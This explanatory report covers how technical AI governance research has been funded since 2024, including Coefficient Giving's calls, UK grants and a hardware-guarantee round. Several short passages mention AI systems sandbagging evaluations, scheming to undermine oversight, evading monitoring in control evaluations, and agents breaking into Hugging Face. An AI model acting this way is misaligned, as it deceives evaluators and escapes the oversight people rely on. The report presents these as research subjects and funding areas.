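# Funding for technical AI governance research since 2024

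## What is technical AI governance research, and which funding counts as funding for it?

Technical AI governance research is technical work that helps governments, companies and the public govern artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers develop ways to test what AI models can do, check how owners use their AI chips, protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and find out whether a developer is following a rule. Since 2024, philanthropies, government institutes, research agencies, AI companies and universities have paid for this work. Much of it goes by other names, such as AI safety, hardware security or resilience, so any figure for the field's funding depends on how the field is defined and how funding is counted.

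### What the field covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a survey by 33 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, gives the fullest definition of the field, which is "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related subjects. "AI governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Under this definition, a method for tracing which of several interacting AI agents caused a loss is technical AI governance research, while a lawyer's study of who should be liable for an agent's acts is AI governance research but not technical.

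Technical AI governance research can show that a policy is needed, for example when progress in video generation gives early warning of convincing deepfakes. It can also help officials choose between policies, since whether registration or disclosure works better may depend on technical details. Finally, it can provide ways to enforce rules or comply with them.

Reuel and colleagues arrange the field's open problems in a grid. One side lists the things to govern: data, compute (chips and data centres), models and algorithms, and deployment. The other side lists six capacities, or things that people who govern AI need to be able to do.

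Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems and their effects on society. Adel Bibi at Oxford leads an assessment project, funded by a British government grant, on agents that operate a computer for their user, sending emails or making bank transfers. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, his team is creating evaluation methods, mapping ways to attack such agents and working towards certifying them. When a model does not show a behaviour in a test, this is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the test may have failed to bring it out.

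Access means outsiders can examine a system and its data without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Andrew Trask and others at OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, have proposed an arrangement in which an auditor submits a query, the owner approves it, and the auditor receives only the result.

Verification is narrower than assessment because it tests a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that a model was trained on a given dataset. Finding out what data went into a model is assessment. One proposed project would verify a chip's location by having trusted servers exchange signals with it and time the replies. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Verifying location would help enforce American export controls on chips, which smugglers can evade because nobody can tell where a chip goes after export.

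Security covers protection against unauthorised access, use or tampering. A typical project is to build a chip enclosure whose wrapping carries an electric current. Cutting the wrapping disturbs the current, which makes the chip erase its secrets. Engineers have not yet made these enclosures work with the heavy cooling and fast connections that AI chips need.

Operationalization turns principles and laws into technical standards and procedures. For example, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $200,000 for the AI Standards Lab to develop standards and frameworks for managing risk, according to its grant page, *AI Standards Lab — AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*.

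Ecosystem monitoring means tracking the development of AI and its consequences. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, keep databases of AI incidents drawn from news articles. These databases omit incidents that never became public, and they lack details such as which safeguards were in place. Researchers could usefully work out what technical information an incident report should contain and how to collect it.

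The boundary between technical AI governance and AI safety research is less clear than the categories in the grid. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, more robust or more capable, unless it supports governance. They acknowledge that security is the area closest to safety. Many engineers would call models that resist retraining for malicious purposes a safety measure, but Reuel and colleagues include them because they would give policymakers more options for the release of open weights.

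### What technical work can and cannot do for policy

Watermarking shows why policymakers need this research. Several governments favoured hidden marks in AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act has provisions on detecting such content, but Reuel and colleagues judged in 2024 that the available tools could not meet those provisions. A law that relies on a weak tool can also make matters worse. For example, a licensing scheme built on unreliable safety tests may admit unsafe products and give the public false confidence.

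Many of the tools in the survey are hypothetical, and it takes no position on whether the policies that would use them are desirable. Some aims conflict. For example, wide access to a model can weaken its security, and hardware that reveals secret training runs could also let a government spy on people who use their chips legitimately. Other problems, such as giving the countries that AI affects a say in international decisions, need mostly political solutions. The survey warns against "techno-solutionism", which means treating social problems as if a technical fix were enough.

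The policy brief attached to the survey recommends open funding calls, and recommends that government AI safety institutes do such research themselves. Three of the survey's authors, including Reuel, acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy. The survey's definition of the field is broad, and the people who wrote it have a stake in the field's growth, though that does not make the definition wrong.

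### A funder's narrower definition

In July 2024, the month the survey appeared, Open Philanthropy opened a call for work on AI governance, with technical AI governance as one of six subject areas. The text of the call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, describes this area as developing and vetting technical mechanisms that make governance measures more effective or feasible, or answering technical questions that can inform decisions. The examples are compute governance, model evaluations, safety and security standards for developers, cybersecurity for model weights, and ways to be transparent while preserving privacy.

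All of that would fit into the survey's grid. The call and the survey differ most in purpose. Open Philanthropy wanted work relevant to global catastrophe, for instance through misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it. Reuel and colleagues don't require this, and they include tools for finding copyrighted material in training data and methods for measuring data centres' water and energy use, neither of which would normally qualify under the call.

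The funder also categorised research differently from the survey. The survey places modelling of how AI might cause harm under ecosystem monitoring, while the call listed it under strategic analysis and threat modelling, and put incident reporting and third-party audits under company policy. In 2025 Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for technical AI safety research, with about $40 million planned. One of its 21 research areas was robust unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Reuel and colleagues count unlearning as a governance tool because it could remedy a developer's use of unlawful data. An unlearning experiment that the survey would class as governance research could therefore be recorded by the funder as safety research.

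The survey's definition is better for classifying individual grants because it does not depend on one funder's priorities. The funder's labels are still useful evidence of what it intended to fund.

### How research grants work

Funders often invite applications through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that sets out the eligible subjects and the terms. Some calls start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that saves both sides from spending time on a full proposal for an unsuitable idea. Coefficient Giving advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on its EOI. It then asked promising applicants for a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours, and a staff member investigated the proposed grant and settled the budget with the applicant. Other funders send proposals to outside reviewers. Funders can also skip applications through active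 grantmaking, in which they define a missing project, find someone to lead it and pay for it.

A project grant pays for one described piece of work, like the $200,000 for the AI Standards Lab. General support is money an organisation may spend as it chooses. Open Philanthropy also recommended $600,000 over three years in general support for GovAI, a research organisation that does both technical and non-technical work. The grant's description gives no split between the two, so anyone counting the technical part has to estimate it. The full grant can be counted as $600,000 in the year of the award or, if spread evenly, as $200,000 a year.

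The amount a funder announces is what it plans to spend, which is different from what it commits to named recipients in awards and what it pays them. The British government announced an initial £4 million for grants for "systemic" AI safety in October 2024, to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 winning projects with grants of up to £200,000 each, so the awards total at most £4 million. Adding the £8.5 million to a total of grants would mix planned spending with committed money.

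Philanthropic records often list grants as "recommended" because the people who choose a grant may be advising a donor who holds the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, with a warning that some might not happen. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, provided $1 million of that total and also mentions the round in its *2024 Grants*. Anyone who adds the two funders' totals without checking for overlap will count that $1 million twice.

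### Three classes of funding

Few funding programs use the name "technical AI governance", and in 2024 the research literature hardly used it either. Reuel and colleagues searched Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository of research papers, for work that combined the word "technical" with AI and governance or regulation, and found no matching title or abstract. Searching grant lists for the name would therefore miss a great deal of relevant funding, but counting all funding from every program that has ever supported such work would include large sums for unrelated research. Sorting programs into three classes avoids both problems.

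| Class | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | The whole program is for technical AI governance | Every grant |
| Listed | The funder names it as one eligible area among several | Grants in that area, by the funder's label or the description of the work |
| Overlapping | The program has another aim but pays for some such work | Only grants whose described work fits the definition |

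Open Philanthropy's 2024 call belongs to the listed class. The Long-Term Future Fund, a general philanthropic fund, belongs to the overlapping class. Linch Zhang, writing for the fund, describes a $40,680 grant towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, where he concentrated on technical AI governance. The grant's title describes the work as "technical AI safety research focused on empowering AI governance interventions", so searching grant titles for "technical AI governance" would miss it. The three classes should have separate totals, because deciding what to count takes almost no judgement for dedicated funding but is almost entirely a matter of judgement for overlapping funding.

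The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $461,000 for TamperSec, a hardware security firm, in its 2024 round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A FlexHEG is a proposed secure processor that checks whether a chip's work obeys agreed rules, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The fund's *Application Announcement* excludes projects unrelated to hardware-enabled AI governance, so the round is dedicated and the whole sum clearly counts, even though its stated purpose is general support. Counting the whole round this way slightly overstates the funding, because it includes general support of $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $29,000 for Mila, a research institute in Quebec, which both do much besides hardware. Those two grants make up about 1% of the round.

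The British scheme is close to the listed class but is better described as overlapping, so each of its grants has to qualify by itself. The scheme aims to protect the social systems and infrastructure in which people use AI, and it excludes work on the models themselves. Its guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), does suggest "governance tools" as a possible subject, including hardware or software that would help to monitor risk, but these tools are only one of many examples.

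C3Infer, a project at Imperial College London led by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi, works on confidential inference, which means running a trained model inside a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. Practical services combine several protected components, and passing data safely between them is slow. In *CAEC*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi, Kogias and colleagues (2025) built a shared memory that only the participating components can read. It cut the processor cycles used for communication by a factor of up to 209 compared with sending encrypted data.

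Reuel and colleagues describe how an auditor could use such technology to test a model inside protected hardware. The hardware would issue a certificate for the exact version tested, and users could later check that their answers came from that version. One obstacle the paper lists is the large amount of computation required. The C3Infer grant counts as overlapping funding because the definition covers tools according to what they can support, and attested inference bears directly on verification and security. The argument for leaving it out is that on the project's page, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, the team presents its aim as practical confidential systems and mentions neither audits nor regulators, and a company with trade secrets could want the same thing.

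A total should add up grants, not publications, because one paper can have several funders. The paper on shared memory acknowledges support from the AI Security Institute's scheme, a British research fellowship and Amazon, and one of its authors had further support from the Royal Society and the US National Science Foundation. Crediting the whole paper to the Institute's scheme would overstate what that grant paid for.

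Oxford's "AI and Hard Choices" was funded by the same scheme, under the same £200,000 ceiling, but does not count as technical AI governance research. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law, and Nick Hawes, a roboticist, want AI systems to recognise choices in which neither option is better but the two are not equal. A recruitment system built this way would identify such a choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang argues for changing AI "at the design level" because regulation alone is not enough. The work is technical and may make AI better aligned with human values, but it does not provide a new way to set, check or enforce rules.

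Some of the other 18 awards are harder to classify. For example, Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing processes for investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them. The subject falls under ecosystem monitoring, but the work may concern organisational behaviour more than engineering. Counting or excluding one such award changes the British total by up to £200,000, or 5% of the maximum total for the 20 grants.

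## How did Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, fund it?

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It recommends grants to Good Ventures, its partner foundation, and to a growing number of other donors. From July 2024 to January 2026, anyone in the world could apply for technical AI governance funding through its call for proposals on AI governance. For part of 2025, it also ran related calls on testing AI capabilities and on technical AI safety. It has since closed all three, and its staff now spend more time deciding which projects should exist and finding people to lead them.

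### The AI governance call

Technical AI governance came first in the list of six subject areas, with five examples. Compute governance works through chips. Training a leading model takes a very large number of them, so a regulator who can count or inspect them learns something about who is training what. Model evaluations test what a model can do, including harmful things. Technical safety and security standards set out a developer's precautions precisely enough for an inspector to check them. Cybersecurity for model weights matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Privacy-preserving transparency would let a developer prove something about a model to an outsider without handing over the model or its data.

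The other five areas were mostly for the legal and political work that such tools would serve. Under policy development, Coefficient Giving wanted government policy proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and implement. Frontier company policy covered the practices of leading developers, such as "if-then commitments", promises to take a certain precaution once a model reaches a certain level of ability. International governance covered coordination between states, and law covered subjects such as liability and antitrust. Strategic analysis and threat modelling covered how fast AI might advance and how it might cause a catastrophe.

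One proposal could span several areas. For example, a team might design a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and also write the if-then commitment that the test would trigger. Half of that project is technical, which is one reason the call's list of subjects doesn't show what share of the call was technical.

Applicants could ask for money for research, training or mentorship, general support, or "other projects". The last category included several kinds of work that Reuel and colleagues would class as technical AI governance, such as a database of AI incidents, a tool for monitoring what AI systems can do, and bug bounties, which reward people who report security flaws.

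For research, the funder preferred a leader with a good record who worked at or with an established institution, such as a think tank or an academic lab, but it would consider newcomers with an especially well-defined project. It also suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This is a demanding test for an engineer, because a faster way to compute on encrypted data is publishable in its own right, but an applicant would also have needed to explain what an auditor or regulator could do with it.

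### From a one-hour form to a grant

Staff aimed to answer each expression of interest, the one-hour form, within three weeks, and most within one. They usually gave no feedback. At this stage they looked mainly at the applicant's "theory of change", track record and strategic judgement. The theory of change was the applicant's account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Strategic judgement meant the ability to decide well under uncertainty, explain one's reasoning openly and keep a sense of scale.

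The written application, including the full proposal, took three to seven hours for someone who already had a plan. The funder aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to investigate. If it did, the applicant could still change the proposal in discussion with the investigator. Staff sometimes consulted outside advisers.

The full review added three criteria. Applicants had to identify the main ways their project could fail or do harm, and the funder preferred a short list of serious risks to an exhaustive one. The budget had to be reasonable for the work, counting any burden on other people, such as evaluators' time. The third criterion was scale, with a first grant usually providing $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. If the work went well, the funder would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, or a "top-up" before the first grant ran out.

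Coefficient Giving set no fixed maximum grant size. It preferred that other funders support projects below $200,000 a year, though people whom those funders had rejected could still apply. The Long-Term Future Fund's $40,680 grant towards Gabriel Mukobi's degree is the kind of grant it preferred to leave to others, probably because investigating a smaller grant doesn't take proportionally less work. General support had to meet a higher standard than a project grant because staff had to assess a whole organisation.

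The money could come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such opportunities. Applicants could choose whether to let the funder share their materials with these donors. Another donor might therefore have funded a successful application, which makes the call's full results harder to trace.

Open Philanthropy soon received more applications than its staff could handle. On 16 October 2024, about three months after launching the call, it announced that many of the applications were strong and that it would raise its bar instead of closing the call. It said it would now reject some proposals that it would previously have taken further, so a rejection after that date is weak evidence that a project was poor.

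### The capability evaluations call

In spring 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed the governance call alongside two others. The call on improving capability evaluations, which closed on 14 April 2025, was also motivated by governance. An if-then commitment is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed the threshold that triggers it, and Open Philanthropy worried that existing tests were not mature enough for this.

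The first of its three areas was benchmarks, meaning standard sets of tasks for repeated use, and in particular benchmarks for AI agents, which pursue complex goals with little supervision. Coefficient Giving was most interested in four abilities:

- automating AI research and development
- adapting quickly to new adversarial settings and mastering them
- undermining human oversight, for instance through scheming or persuasion
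- carrying out cyberattacks, from the first step to the last

The funder wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger. On many tests, a low score gives some reassurance but a high score proves little, because the tasks are only loosely related to real harm. In its call, the funder asked for tasks that are the difficult, necessary steps of a plausible catastrophe, so that success would be strong evidence of a dangerous ability. By this standard, a test of hacking is better than a test of general programming, and a test of the hardest parts of hacking is better still. The tasks would probably need to challenge the world's best experts and take them days. The funder pointed to how quickly models had improved on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Leading models scored below 2% when it appeared, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 25%.

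The second area was the science of evaluation. Better prompts, tools or further training can improve a trained model's abilities, so a test result can soon be out of date. Researchers could study how large these gains are and which of them call for a new test, or look for cheap tests that predict the results of expensive ones. They could also study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Earlier work had shown that further training can efficiently bring out abilities that researchers had locked behind a password, and the funder asked whether such training would also reliably reveal sandbagging.

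The third area was access for outside evaluators. Developers need tighter security as their models become more valuable to thieves, but tighter security makes the models harder for outsiders to examine. One open question was how much an auditor must know about a model's training to judge a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Another was which kinds of access each test requires, from ordinary queries to the full weights.

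The funder also asked for work on "verifiable model auditing", in which the developer keeps the model and the auditor still gets a trustworthy result. It named three possible methods. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the private data behind it. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on data that stays encrypted. Secure enclaves are protected areas of a processor, which Imperial College's C3Infer project also uses. Researchers were to estimate what each method would cost for a model with a trillion parameters, and whether it would still work if the auditor was not allowed to learn the model's design and the developer was not allowed to see the test. They also had to consider how an auditor could confirm which version of a model had run. The funder thought such methods would need "significant breakthroughs" before they were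 practical for the most advanced models.

Nearly all of this is technical AI governance under the survey's definition. The first two areas belong to assessment, and the third to access and verification. The call therefore fits the dedicated class, although its name doesn't mention governance. The second area qualifies because the survey excludes only work that directly makes AI safer, more robust or more capable, and measuring ability does not do that. It is still the most doubtful of the three, since a developer could use a good forecast of a model's abilities to plan its next product. When the call closed, the funder redirected later applicants to the governance call, which suggests it saw the two as closely related.

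An earlier round gives some evidence of what such grants achieve. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks for agents built on language models. Among the projects it funded were LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, and Cybench, which uses cybersecurity exercises, the hardest of which take people days. The British and American AI safety institutes used both benchmarks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

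The same benchmarks also show how quickly such work becomes outdated. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench remained harder, but it doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable kind of previously unknown software flaw. Funders who pay for benchmarks to inform governments can expect to keep replacing them.

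### The technical AI safety call

The other 2025 call was for technical AI safety research. Coefficient Giving expected to spend $40 million on it within about five months, and had more available if the applications were good enough. It sorted 21 research areas into five clusters: adversarial testing, sophisticated misbehaviour by models, the internal workings of models, theoretical grounds for trusting them, and alternative approaches. It marked eight areas as favourites and set a higher bar for three others.

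None of the 21 areas had governance in its name, so the call belongs in the overlapping class. Two areas, robust unlearning and testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, fit the survey's definition fairly well. The second would help an evaluator decide how far to trust a reassuring result. Two more would count on a broader reading. Control evaluations test whether monitoring and other restraints would hold if an AI system tried to get round them, and the other area aimed to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

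Assuming the $40 million was split equally among all 21 areas, the two that most clearly count as technical AI governance would have received about $3.8 million, and all four about $7.6 million. The funder's favourite areas included the other two but neither of the clearest two, so the $3.8 million estimate may well be too high.

Applicants to the safety research call first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund anything from access to commercial models to the launch of a new institute. The governance call preferred larger projects, so while both calls were open, a researcher who needed $80,000 for a study of unlearning had good reason to present it as safety research. Applications were due by 15 April 2025, but researchers could apply late, under a higher bar, until 15 July.

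### Which grants paid for governance work?

Open Philanthropy's public records label grants by focus area, such as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". These labels don't show which grants came through the governance call or how much of a grant was for technical work, so they can't be used to total the call's grants. Individual grants still show the range of work Open Philanthropy supported. The last column of this table applies the survey's definition to each grant's stated purpose.

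| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Technical AI governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | Standards and frameworks for managing AI risk | Yes |
| GovAI | $600,000 over three years | General support | Partly |
| RAND | $5 million (2024) | Emerging technology initiatives | Unclear |
| RAND | $2.5 million (2024) | Emerging technology fellowships and research | Unclear |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years (2026) | Benchmarks, data on AI progress, economics of AI | Mostly |
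| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years (2026) | Expansion of its technical safety research | In small part |
| Resolution | $160 million (2026) | Alignment research | No |
| Institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million (2026) | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety | No |

Open Philanthropy said the two payments to RAND, an American policy research organisation, were gifts to be spent at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. RAND's work includes *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that defines levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. The evaluations call used those levels in a question about how outsiders could test a model under strict security. However, RAND's receipt of the gifts does not show that they funded the report. Nor can the full $7.5 million be counted as funding for technical AI governance, because "emerging technology"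 is a much wider subject and part of the money was for fellowships.

Some of Open Philanthropy's governance grants were narrower in purpose. It had earlier recommended $154,801 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for AI governance work focused on hardware security features. The grant is small, but its description makes it easier to classify than either gift to RAND.

Epoch AI is the largest recipient in the table whose work is mainly technical AI governance. It measures AI progress, for example by tracking models' benchmark scores over time, which counts as assessment and ecosystem monitoring under the survey's definition. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the new grant is more than double what the funder gave Epoch in the previous four years, and will help it roughly triple its capacity. Spread evenly, the grant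 comes to almost $23 million a year. Some of it will pay for new work on the economics of AI, which may not count as technical, but the renewal is still larger than the planned budget of the 2025 safety call.

A recipient's usual field is a poor guide to whether it does governance work. Redwood Research, for example, is a safety laboratory known for its research on AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to evade human oversight. But its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, also helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent technical investigation like this counts as governance work under the survey's definition. The $70 million is for expanding the whole laboratory, though, and probably only a small part of it will pay for such investigations.

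The funder and the people it supports also influence each other. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI and Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, were among those who commented on drafts of the evaluations call. In a small field, a funder that wants expert advice can hardly avoid asking people it may later support. The priorities in the funder's calls therefore partly reflect the views of researchers already in the field and are not independent evidence of what governments need.

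### Why the governance call closed

The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it was pleased with the applications it had funded and expected its overall giving to AI governance to keep growing that year, but it had decided to move staff from handling the call to "proactively identifying and addressing gaps".

The head of the funder's AI governance and policy team had explained the reasoning some weeks earlier in a recruitment notice, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, arguing that most of the activities that would help the world through the arrival of very powerful AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. This is consistent with the large number of strong applications in October 2024. Researchers tend to propose what they already know how to do, so a funder can receive more good proposals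 than it can read and still get none for a tool that nobody has started to build.

Active grantmaking is meant to deal with this. Staff define the missing project, find a suitable founder, and then have to persuade that person to take the money and build it, adapting the plan to the founder's strengths and views. One of the notice's examples was software to help AI companies detect and block attempts to smuggle model weights out of their networks. A grantmaker now outlines such a project and looks for a security engineer to take it on, instead of waiting for one to think of it, hear about the call and apply.

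The drawback of active grantmaking is that it takes more staff time. The funder does much of the work of developing the idea and assembling a team, which applicants for an ordinary grant have done before the funder judges their proposal. The same small staff could not easily do this and also read every expression of interest. The only evidence that the method works is the funder's own judgement. The team's head wrote that the team had used it several times "to (I think) great success", but did not describe the cases.

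The change also gives the funder more say, and researchers less, over which subjects are studied. Important tools will appear sooner if the funder's staff are right about what is missing, but outsiders with good ideas have fewer ways to correct them if they overlook something. The change may be particularly hard on university groups, because a laboratory that wanted $300,000 for one study of privacy-preserving audits was well suited to the governance call but has little reason to found an organisation.

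### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a new public call based on the same idea. *Project Tailwind* invites people to found "ambitious AI safety initiatives". The funder has published a list of projects it wants, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* also invites other proposals that directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, which partly answers the worry about outsiders' ideas.

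Funding comes in three sizes. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million give people 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and build a team, and individuals can apply before setting up a legal entity. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months. The funder will also consider giving $20 million to $200 million or more to an exceptional founding team or an established organisation. Recipients can apply for the next size as soon as the work is going well. For-profit companies can receive money only if they are public-benefit corporations, which have a social purpose in their charter.

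The smallest grants are about the same size as a typical first grant under the governance call. In 2024 the funder discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and usually treated them as outside the scope of that call, but it is now looking for founders and hopes to recruit some from the staff of leading AI companies. It still advises them to speak first to anyone already working on the problem, since a new team within an existing organisation may be better.

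Decisions are also supposed to be faster. Promising candidates submit a proposal and have a short pitch meeting, and the funder aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. Across its AI work, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. With fewer people checking each grant, more depends on the judgement of the person who proposes it. Applicants are also less sure of getting a reply. In 2024 the funder planned to reply to every expression of interest, but it does not expect to answer every submission to Tailwind.

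Tailwind belongs in the overlapping class because its stated subject is AI safety, but it could pay for a good deal of technical AI governance. In *About Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving says that AI lacks equivalents of aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators and of finance's independent auditors. It also says it is particularly interested in founders who have built complex hardware or security-critical systems, or who have worked in auditing. Such founders could build the inspection and verification tools that the governance call asked for.

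In October 2026 the call was still open with no deadline, according to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and the funder's capacity-building team was also taking general applications. Coefficient Giving had run another AI-related call that year, but its purpose was different from that of technical AI governance. It offered $10–30 million for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially in poorer countries, and closed on 21 August. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes it as covering research and policy development but not focusing on building AI tools. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the funder's main page on its AI grants, features Project Tailwind as its call for founders. When the funder closed the governance call in January, it thought it would probably open others on the subject but had not decided when.

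## Which programs paid for hardware and verification research?

Since 2024, two philanthropic calls have been entirely for hardware that could help people govern AI, so both belong to the dedicated class. The Survival and Flourishing Fund held a round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, issued a call in 2025 for a wider range of devices and planned to award $2–10 million. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, also offers grants for secure computing, but only part of its program overlaps with this work.

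Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features in or around an AI chip that verify or enforce a rule about how or where someone uses it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives two examples of similar features already in consumer electronics. Apple uses iPhone hardware to stop people installing apps from outside its App Store, and Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics processing units (GPUs) to keep them available for gaming. Most AI developers train their models on GPUs. A regulator could use an HEM to check that an exported chip is still in the right country, or that nobody has trained a larger model than a treaty allows.

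### The FlexHEG round

Many HEMs enforce a single rule, which the designer has to choose in advance. Nobody yet knows which rules governments will agree on, so a FlexHEG would accept new rules after the chip's manufacture. The Survival and Flourishing Fund based its call on the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) and the longer *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, which propose placing a secure "compliance processor" beside the chip's main processor.

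Suppose several countries agree to limit the number of arithmetic operations in any one training run. They write the limit as software, and each country signs it digitally. Each chip's compliance processor accepts the rule only if it carries all the required signatures. From then on, an "interlock" sends every instruction through the compliance processor before the main processor can load it. Compliance processors on different chips exchange authenticated messages, so they can add up the operations in a run that uses thousands of chips and stop the run at the limit.

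The tamper-resistant enclosure is meant to stop an owner from disconnecting the compliance processor. It needs an offline power source so that it still works when someone unplugs the machine. The design also needs a protected clock, because an owner could otherwise get around a monthly allowance by changing the date.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted prototypes within 12 months and was willing to pay extra for early completion, which it called "trading money for speed". It described its goal using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a proven system). It expected most components to start at levels 2 to 4, between a concept and a laboratory test, and wanted them to reach 6 or 7, where a prototype works in realistic conditions.

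Individuals, charities and companies could apply until 6 October 2024. Recipients had to publish their designs and software under open licences, but the fund allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper detectors, which are easier to defeat when attackers know how they work. It also invited projects to look for weaknesses in the FlexHEG design or challenge its assumptions.

The fund had planned to distribute $1–4 million and slightly exceeded this. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, from the Future of Life Institute, and from Blake Borgeson, who co-founded the biotechnology company Recursion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended these grants:

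| Recipient | Jaan Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Blake Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
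| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

All of Tallinn's money went to three engineering firms, and all of the Institute's went to universities and non-profits. Borgeson contributed to every grant, but $333,000 of his $400,000 went to the firms. In total, the firms received about $3 million, or 74% of the round. The fund gives no reason for the split. Funders could adjust the final amounts, and one possible explanation is that a non-profit such as the Institute finds it simpler to give to universities and charities.

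The Survival and Flourishing Fund's FlexHEG round was about a fifth the size of its main 2024 round, which distributed $19.86 million according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. By May 2026 the fund had not announced a second FlexHEG round.

### How the S-process divides the money

The fund chose these amounts through its S-process, short for "simulation process". Four "recommenders" assessed the applications, and two of them, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to make their names public. Each recommender estimated the marginal value of funding each project, meaning how much good the next sum of money would do. This value usually falls as a project receives more, because the first $100,000 might pay for an essential engineer and the fifth only for slightly better equipment.

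Each funder made similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct the next sum. Software used all these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the money. The recommenders discussed the applications and revised their estimates during the round, and the funders then settled the final amounts.

Here is an invented example, much simpler than the real process. One funder has $300,000 to give away in blocks of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have scored three projects:

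| Use of the next $100,000 | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure, first block | 10 | 3 |
| Enclosure, second block | 8 | 2 |
| Processor, first block | 4 | 9 |
| Processor, second block | 3 | 5 |
| Survey, first block | 7 | 7 |

The funder values letting Ana direct a first block at 10, a second at 7 and a third at 4. For Ben, the values are 8, 5 and 3.

1. Ana directs the first block, because 10 is more than 8. She gives it to the enclosure, which has her highest score.
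2. Ben directs the next block, because his first is worth 8 to the funder and Ana's second is worth 7. He gives it to the processor.
3. Ana directs the last block, because her 7 is more than Ben's 5. More money for the enclosure is worth 8 to her and the survey is worth 7, so the enclosure gets it.

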